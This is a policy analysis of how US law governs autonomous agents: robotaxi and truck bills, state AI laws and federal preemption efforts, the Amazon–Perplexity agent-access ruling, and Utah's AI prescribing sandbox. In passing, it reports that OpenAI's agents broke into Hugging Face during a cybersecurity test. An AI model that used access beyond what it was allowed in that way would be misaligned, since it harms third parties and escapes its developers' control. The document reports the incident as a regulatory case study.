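| State rules displaced | Automatically, once a safety case exists | One at a time, after a federal proceeding |
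| Committee vote | 12–11, in subcommittee | 62–2, in full committee |

When the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62–2 on May 22, 2026, members were voting on hundreds of billions of dollars for roads and transit in their districts, so the result does not measure support for driverless trucks alone. The bill's two paragraphs about beacons were unlikely to change many votes. The truck title also gave opponents more than the SELF DRIVE Act did, including worker training grants and labor seats on the advisory committee.

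### Losing state power before a national standard exists

Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act argue that automated vehicles will save lives and that companies need one set of rules to deploy them. Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, said the technology would reduce human error, which he blamed for most crashes. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, told the House that the vehicles would also help older and disabled people, and that other countries were competing to dominate the industry. These arguments make a stronger case for driverless cars than for overriding state rules, since Waymo has grown quickly under those rules.

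A better argument for national rules is that vehicles move between states. This argument is strong for trucks, which need consent from every state on their route, and weak for taxis, most of which never leave one city. Yet Congress has put the narrow preemption clause in a bill for trucks, and the broad one in a bill whose main beneficiaries would include robotaxi companies.

Opponents argue that states would lose their power before a national standard was in place to replace it. Democrats on the subcommittee called the preemption premature, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, and the Center for Auto Safety (2026) objected to a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". Unions also opposed the bill.

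The January draft supports the charge. Its preemption clause would apply to any manufacturer with a safety case as soon as the president signed the bill. If Congress had enacted the draft in early December 2026, the department's standard would not have been due for almost ten months, and the only consequence of missing that deadline would have been a report to Congress.

The gap could last much longer for rules on how well a car must drive. The standard due in 2027 would require a safety case but not a specific level of performance. NHTSA is working on performance requirements through a $5 million research consortium, announced in July 2026, whose three-year program may not finish until 2029.

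A state could lose its power to require a permit because of a safety case that no official had read. The manufacturer writes the safety case, and Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety pointed out that nobody has to submit one routinely. Supporters can reply that the statute would list from the beginning what a safety case must contain, and that NHTSA could still order recalls. But even if NHTSA asked for a safety case, the agency might struggle to reject it. Sidley notes that the draft's tests for driving systems use words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", whereas the law governing federal vehicle standards requires objective terms.

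Congress could meet most of this objection by delaying preemption until the national standard takes effect, or until NHTSA has reviewed the company's safety case. The truck title already comes close to this, because FMCSA can set aside a state rule only after comparing it with a federal one.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more data on unexpected stops and how they affect first responders. The draft defines a reportable crash by criteria such as a death, a serious injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, so most of the stalls during the San Francisco blackout would not have counted.

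### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The subcommittee sent the SELF DRIVE Act to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, where Republicans and Democrats have not agreed on it. The committee approved a broader vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1, according to Congress Docket, but that bill has no major provisions on automated vehicles.

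The BUILD America bill got further in committee, but Congress did not pass it before existing programs were due to expire on September 30. House leaders put off a floor vote until after the August recess, according to Ogozalek's *Graves* (2026). The Senate's version was slowed because several committees share responsibility for highway legislation, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). Congress extended the existing programs to December 11, by votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) from the public transit association APTA.

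Another extension looks likely. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, whose committee handles highways, wants to continue current programs through September 2027, according to Planetizen's *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout* (2026). She thinks the extension may need a transfer of as much as $5 billion, because the fund that pays for transit could run out by late summer. Bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If Capito gets a plain extension, the sponsors of both bills will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, and until then FMCSA will decide whether trucks may use beacons and the states will decide whether trucks may run without a driver.

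## Software agents, state AI laws and federal attempts to override them

A company can release a coding or shopping agent in all fifty states at once, because no federal or state agency issues permits for such software. A driverless truck, by contrast, can't cross from Texas into Louisiana unless Louisiana allows it. States still regulate software agents, mostly by placing duties on the companies that build or use them. Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to override those laws.

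### Release first, oversight later

Software is lawful by default. A company can put an agent that writes code, browses the web or answers customers on sale as it would a word processor. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, the most capable ones, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the formula for the chance that a place opens, pⁿ, the number of required consents, n, is therefore zero, so the chance is one for any positive p, however reluctant officials are.

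Governments mostly act on software agents after something has gone wrong, except when an agent takes on work that the law reserves for licensed people, such as prescribing. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC didn't need an AI statute because it already had power over unfair or deceptive business practices.

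In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Four months passed between the break-in and the suit, and a judgment could take years. The California DMV could restrict Waymo's freeway driving within days because it had granted Waymo's permit. The state had never granted OpenAI a permit, so it has to persuade a court. But requiring a permit for each setting would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not deployed them anywhere a regulator might have refused them. A rule would have had to cover the developer's own conduct to prevent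 it.

Attorney General Todd Blanche has opposed new AI laws, arguing that existing ones are enough (Charles 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, on the conservative site Townhall). In November 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Blanche has a point, since fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. But prosecution works less well against a company that meant no harm and tested its agents carelessly, and it doesn't warn officials before harm occurs.

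### What state AI laws attach to

State AI laws attach to the developer of a model, to a decision that software helps to make, or to a named use.

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for reporting. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day. From 2028 it will also require an annual independent audit, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

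These laws apply to a model however it is used, so the same framework covers a coding agent and a program that screens tenants. None of them requires state approval before release, and a company with a weak framework can still release its model. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Developers probably have more to fear from the publicity when they report an incident.

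Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care and to assess the systems' impact every year. On May 14, 2026, before that law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 to replace it. The new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to software that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or education, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and recordkeeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The privacy group EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the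 industries likely to use such software are exempt.

Minnesota's HF 1606 targets a specific use of AI. Since August 2026 it has barred anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" images with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. Elon Musk's company xAI says in its complaint against the law that a company can be liable even if it neither knew of the image nor intended it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). State bans on AI therapy also target a specific use. Such laws can keep an agent out of a setting entirely, while the developer and decision laws allow it under certain conditions.

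### One hiring assistant in three states

Suppose an employer uses an agent that reads job applications, ranks them and rejects the bottom half without a person approving each rejection. A small vendor built the agent on a large developer's model. Each state's laws treat these three companies differently.

From January 2027, Colorado will require the employer to tell applicants about the software. A rejected applicant can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. The vendor must keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If an employer failed to notify 300 rejected applicants and a court counted each one separately, the maximum penalty would be $6 million.

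In Illinois, the model's developer must comply with SB 315, and the employer must comply with an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act. The amendment, in force since January 2026, requires notice to applicants and forbids uses of AI in hiring that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. If the vendor is too small for SB 315, it may have no duty of its own under either law.

In New York State, the developer is subject to the RAISE Act, and the employer's duties depend on the city. New York City's Local Law 144 bars an employer from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Local Law 144 does not impose these duties on an employer hiring in Buffalo.

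| Place | Developer of the model | Employer | Official approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from 2027 | No separate frontier law | Notice, correction, some human review | None |
| Illinois | Safety framework, audits from 2028 | Notice, no discriminatory effect | None |
| New York City | Safety framework, incident reports from 2027 | Yearly bias audit, notice | None |

New York City's audit comes closest to a required consent, because the employer can't lawfully start without it. But the employer chooses the auditor, and no official has to accept the result.

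Colorado's right to human review also takes far less staff time than the human monitor that Minneapolis wanted in every robotaxi. If a tenth of those 300 rejected applicants asked for a review, and each review took 20 minutes, the employer would spend ten hours on them. Reviewing some decisions afterward works for job applications because the employer can reverse a rejection, at least until it fills the post, but a review can't undo a robotaxi collision.

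### When a website owner says no

A shopping agent works on websites whose owners may not want it there. Robotaxis face a similar problem at airports, but courts have only begun to decide whether a website owner's refusal is legally binding.

In an early test case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant an identifying "user-agent string", a line of text that websites use to see what kind of software is visiting, so Amazon could not recognize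 and block the Assistant that way.

On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet Assistant from Amazon's password-protected pages. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On that reading, a shopping agent needs permission from both the customer and the store.

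The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the order on August 4. The anti-hacking statute applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the court first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. To access a computer means to enter the system itself, and "whoever" refers to a person, not a software tool.
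2. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.
3. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers never do so directly.
4. The user has therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, and Perplexity has not.

The court also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price for a customer. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

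For now, the customer's consent is probably enough under the anti-hacking laws in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. The ruling was preliminary, and the court left open claims based on contract or Amazon's terms of service. It also noted that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers. An agent that shops overnight from its maker's own servers could therefore need the store's consent even if the same model working through the customer's laptop does not.

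This gives developers a reason to route their agents through users' computers, much as robotaxi companies keep steering wheels in their cars to avoid needing a federal exemption. The distinction is only loosely related to risk. An agent that acts for longer without supervision can do more damage before anyone notices, but whether its messages pass through the user's computer has little to do with how well it shops.

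Website owners can also ban agents in their terms of service and sue for breach of contract. They can try to block agents technically, though that is harder when an agent doesn't identify itself. Stores probably won't sue each customer who uses an agent, so I expect most of the pressure to fall on the companies that make the agents.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing nearly all state and local laws that regulate AI. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how supporters then cut the ban to five years, exempted "generally applicable" laws and made the ban a condition of new federal broadband money, before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

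The moratorium would have applied to almost every law that mentions AI, including the developer laws, Colorado's law and bans on specific uses. It covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it might also have applied to California's permits for driverless cars. An override that broad could have let AI agents into new settings, such as therapy in states that ban AI therapists.

But the exemption for generally applicable laws would have kept some of the strongest barriers in place, such as New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule, while newer laws written specifically to govern agents would have been overridden.

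Bullock's main objection is that Congress has never displaced so much state law on a new technology without putting federal rules in its place. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state rules on airlines' rates, routes and services, but states kept their laws on airport zoning and on liability for damaged luggage. Cities were the first to regulate electricity, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of wholesale sales between states. Bullock argues that nobody could have worked out these divisions of authority a few years after the technology appeared, so Congress should override narrow categories of state law as it adopts matching federal policies.

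Supporters of an early federal override argue that premature state rules can be hard to undo and that a polarized Congress may not manage to pass a series of small bills. Bullock accepts that these are real concerns but replied in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers. SB 53 has since taken effect, but publishing a framework and reporting incidents is not a heavy burden for the large companies it covers. Also that November, congressional Republicans tried again to pass an override, by attaching it to the annual defense bill, and failed again.

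### The executive order and its lawsuits

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a litigation task force against state AI laws. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the order set out a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting such laws. An executive order can't displace state law by itself, and any challenge needs a legal ground that a court will accept.

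The Justice Department first intervened on April 24, 2026, when it moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. The law would have required companies to prevent unintentional disparate effects by race and sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The department probably relied on equal protection because preemption was a weak argument. Congress had passed no general AI statute that Colorado's law could conflict with.

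Polis signed the replacement law 20 days later. The timing suggests that the suit had some influence, but Colorado had already amended the act once, and the state's attorney general, whom xAI was suing, was already skeptical of it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The suit was still pending in May, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that it could delay the new law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

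The department went less far in Minnesota, where it filed a statement of interest on August 18 in xAI's suit against the state's nudification ban. xAI argues that the ban violates the First Amendment. The department argued that the ban reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the ban. The judge heard the case on August 19 and promised a ruling soon.

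A win against Colorado's 2024 law would have spared employers and developers some duties, but the hiring assistant was already lawful there. A win in Minnesota would again allow a use that the state has banned, though xAI's policies already prohibit users from making nude or sexualized images of real people without consent.

### The House draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would not cover state laws on the use or deployment of models.

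Roll Call reported that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the bill doesn't distinguish from preemption. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards that replaced these laws.

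| State rule | 2025 moratorium, as amended | June 2026 House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developer laws in California, New York and Illinois | Fall | Fall for three years |
| Colorado's law on consequential decisions | Falls | Mostly survives |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Probably falls | Probably survives |
| California's permits for driverless cars | Open to dispute | Survive |
| New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule | Survives | Survives |

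The draft would not open any new setting to AI agents, because it would leave rules on use and deployment to the states. Such rules keep driverless taxis out of Washington, D.C., which has a rule about who must be in the car, and New York, which has one about steering. They also include some states' bans on AI therapy. The laws the draft would override make developers publish, report and submit to audits, and none of them bars an agent from a place or a kind of work. The broad vehicle bill in the House could open new settings because it would override rules on deployment.

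Some laws cover both the development and the use of AI. Colorado's law gives duties to companies that build decision software and to those that use it, and a vendor could argue that its duties regulate development. Critics of the draft predicted that it would preempt more state law in practice than its sponsors claimed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor of state AI laws into a federal ceiling.

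In exchange, the draft would impose national duties, so it comes closer to Bullock's standard than the moratorium did. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The frameworks would cover a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and would therefore address agents still in testing, like those that broke into Hugging Face. A similar break-in would count as catastrophic only if it threatened that much harm. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, which equals New York's maximum for an entire first offense.

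### The Senate draft of autumn 2026

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger bill. It would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. These details come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks.

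The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published its text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell which ones. If the override covered only laws on developers, it would not allow agents anywhere new, for the same reason as the House draft. If it covered laws on how AI is used, its effects could be closer to the moratorium's.

The power to block releases would change more than the override of state laws would. It would be the first national veto over software agents, and no one could lawfully deploy a blocked model in any setting in any state. It would still be weaker than a permit requirement, because developers could release a model if the government did nothing. How often the government used the power would depend on what it could learn before release, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal must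 require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

### Where the fight stands

By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Five days earlier, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*). The House draft would take authority over AI development away from the states, but Congress could instead set federal rules as a minimum and leave state laws in place.

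Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws by early December 2026, and Democrats will control it from January. The New York, Illinois and Colorado laws are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the current Congress ends. A later override would displace rules that companies had already started to follow. Until Congress passes one, a company can release a coding, shopping or customer service agent nationwide without government approval, but must then comply with any state laws that apply to the model, the decision or the use.

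## Agents that do licensed work or fly

An AI model can work as a shopping agent without a regulator's approval, but it needs approval to renew prescriptions or give legal advice, because states reserve that work for licensed people. A delivery drone needs approval because it is an aircraft, and one national agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, controls American airspace.

### How licensing creates a required consent

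A licensing law defines an activity, such as practicing medicine, and forbids anyone without a license from doing it. Software can't take the exams or hold a license, so a program that does the work breaks the law. Coding agents are allowed by default, but an agent that does licensed work is forbidden unless the agency that licenses people for that work consents.

A company can deal with the prohibition by having a licensed person approve each act, but then its software is only an assistant. Or it can persuade the legislature to change the definition of the profession. Texas changed its definition in 1999, months after a federal court barred the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and leases, as unlicensed practice of law. The new wording exempted software that carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

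The remaining option is to ask the regulator not to enforce the law against one product. A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme that does this by suspending named rules for a supervised trial. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential sandbox in 2016, and Arizona copied the idea for financial products in 2018. Utah created one for AI in any regulated field in 2024.

### Who controls medicine

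States license doctors and pharmacists, but several national bodies also control parts of medicine.

| Body | What it controls | Can Utah's sandbox set its rules aside? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's Division of Professional Licensing | Who may practice and prescribe | Yes |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices, including some software | No |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Who may prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids | No |
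| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | What federal health insurance pays for | No |

Federal law also relies on state licensing. A pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to prescribe it. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA cleared it. The bill's sponsor evidently doubted that existing law allows this.

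The FDA authorized an autonomous medical system, IDx-DR, in 2018, long before any state did. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. The company first had to test it on 900 patients at 10 clinics, where it detected the disease 87.4% of the time. Medicare has had a billing code for such tests since 2021. Retinal screening was a fairly safe place to start, because a positive result only sends the patient to an eye doctor. A missed case is worse, but many of these patients were not getting regular eye exams anyway.

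### What Utah can suspend

Utah's AI office can grant regulatory relief only if the head of the agency that oversees the field also signs the agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. By statute, each agreement must specify the relief granted, the safeguards and the limits on how the company may use the AI (Utah Legislature, 2024). A trial runs for up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by a year each time.

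The first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Its terms are set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. The division promised not to enforce:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription;
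- some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients their medical records;
- rules on unprofessional conduct, against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber.

All other law stays in force, including federal law, privacy law and a patient's right to sue. The state can't promise that federal agencies will stay out. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether a prescribing program is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether only licensed humans may prescribe. The FDA has not authorized any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for authorization, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The program therefore depends on the FDA not intervening as well as on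 Utah's permission.

The third promise leaves a gap in accountability. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and the office says in its published answers that the licensing standards for those doctors are "untouched". But the division has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely because their name is on renewals that the AI decided. An injured patient can still sue, so the company's insurance matters more than usual. Utah requires companies in the sandbox to self-insure or buy malpractice cover for the AI's errors.

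### Renewing prescriptions

Doctronic approached the state about five months before its January 2026 launch, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The parties signed within about three months of that approach. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed.
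3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
4. It sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, or passes the case to a doctor if anything is unclear.

The agent can't start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had about 190 medicines and no controlled substances. The count is a poor measure of risk, because the list ranged from melatonin, vitamin D and aspirin, which anyone can buy without a prescription, to blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

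The evidence Utah had before launch came from urgent care. Company scientists compared the AI with doctors in 500 cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. Utah officials said the analysis helped them decide to proceed, according to Medical Economics (2026). But urgent care cases are mostly new complaints, and agreement on how to treat a sore throat is weak evidence about whether somebody should stay on a blood thinner for another 90 days.

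Utah dealt with this uncertainty by approving agents in stages and loosening human supervision as results come in. California's vehicle permits are similar, but Utah counts patients or prescriptions instead of miles. The office later made agreements with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, and with Nolla Health for acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
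|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew common medicines | Renew psychiatric medicines | Write first prescriptions for acne |
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients (later 250 prescriptions per drug group) | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| After that | 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
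| Required agreement with doctors | No figure in the agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

A high agreement threshold is good at catching an AI that is often wrong. If doctors disagreed with 4% of Legion's renewals, the AI would have only about a 3% chance of passing the first stage. Like California's mileage rule, the threshold is poor at catching rare, serious errors. An AI that made one dangerous renewal in every 1,000, on average, would have a 78% chance of making none in the first 250 cases and a 29% chance of making none in all 1,250.

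Counting patients in total also had a weakness. If blood thinners made up 4% of Doctronic's renewals, the first 250 would include about ten of them. The AI could then send blood thinners to pharmacies before a doctor had checked them, based mostly on its record with other drugs, such as cholesterol pills. Utah has since changed the contract so that each group of medicines moves to this stage only after 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups match the nine or so classes on the drug list, doctors will have to approve about 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can issue drugs from every group ahead of a doctor's review.

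### What the first months showed

About three months after launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of any benefit.

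Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main results from the pilot's first five months, which appeared in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

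For every 1,000 requests, that means:

- The AI would renew about 720. The first doctor would hesitate over about 65 of these, and neither doctor would approve about 22.
- It would pass about 280 to a doctor, who would consider about 87 of those referrals overly cautious.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second doctors reviewed only the cases that the first doctors had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Even 97% would fall below the threshold Utah set for Legion.

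The doubtful renewals were probably not very dangerous. The disagreements reported up to about the third month ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. But in Doctronic's last stage, doctors would check only 5–10% of renewals, so they would never see at least nine in ten cases like those 22.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests after seeing how many referrals were overly cautious. That would save patients time, but it would also let through more bad renewals unless the AI got better at telling them from good ones. An agreement rate measured before such a change is weak evidence of how the system performs afterward.

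### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions to Utah adults who had never had one, for as little as $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI reviews photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions, then picks from treatments that doctors approved in advance. It may prescribe creams and gels but not pills. It must turn away or refer anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. The trial ends on October 5, 2027.

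The table shows Nolla's sequence of checks, but the state's published answers are stricter in places. In those answers, two independent doctors approve every prescription in the first stage, and at least 10% of prescriptions are sampled in the last. The answers also bar a trial from advancing if the AI has missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refuse. Anyone relying on the safeguards should check the signed agreement, because the summaries don't match.

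Utah allowed AI to renew prescriptions before it allowed AI to issue new ones, which the state treats as the greater clinical responsibility. A renewal repeats a doctor's decision, whereas Nolla's AI has to make the diagnosis. But the harm from a mistake depends more on the drug than on whether the prescription is new. The wrong acne cream usually causes irritated skin and a few wasted weeks, while renewing a blood thinner for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer could kill them. If Utah had ordered its trials by possible harm, it would probably have started with acne creams or the mildest third of Doctronic's list.

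Applicants partly determined the order in which Utah allowed agents. Doctronic proposed prescription renewals, and its founders chose Utah for what Oskowitz called the "most mature AI sandbox". According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, Utah's earlier agreements were for ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions. Talking to distressed teenagers is not the least dangerous use to start with. The state screens proposals for danger and has kept out emergency care and unstable patients, but it can only choose among the proposals it gets.

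*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state's three newest trials could eventually run without human review. Besides Nolla's, they include a renewal service from August AI and exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy from Expect Fitness. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment. Doctronic hopes to add new prescriptions for low-risk cases, such as antibiotics (Fortune, 2026).

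### The doctors' objections

Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic trial only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

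The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that outside clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. A company would ordinarily worry most about the medical board, but Utah's sandbox did not require the board's consent.

The state's first answer applies only to the first stage. The board was objecting to a program meant to stop having doctors approve every renewal.

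A better reply compares the AI with current refill practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that busy clinics often approve refills in batches with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. In Utah, a pharmacist may already dispense a 30-day emergency refill, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization. Oskowitz argues that the AI can be more thorough than a rushed visit. That may well be right for some patients, since the AI asks all of them about side effects and interactions.

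The memorandum also concedes that this reply has a weakness, because a chatbot has only the dispensing record and the patient's answers, whereas an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. Missing records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic handles, because the right dose depends on changes in kidney function or blood pressure. The office nevertheless decided against requiring access to medical records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share records or accept a free telehealth visit, and that it record why any patient declines.

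One of its reasons was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed requiring laboratory results for patients on certain blood thinners and on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill, so the list was apparently less safe than that argument assumed.

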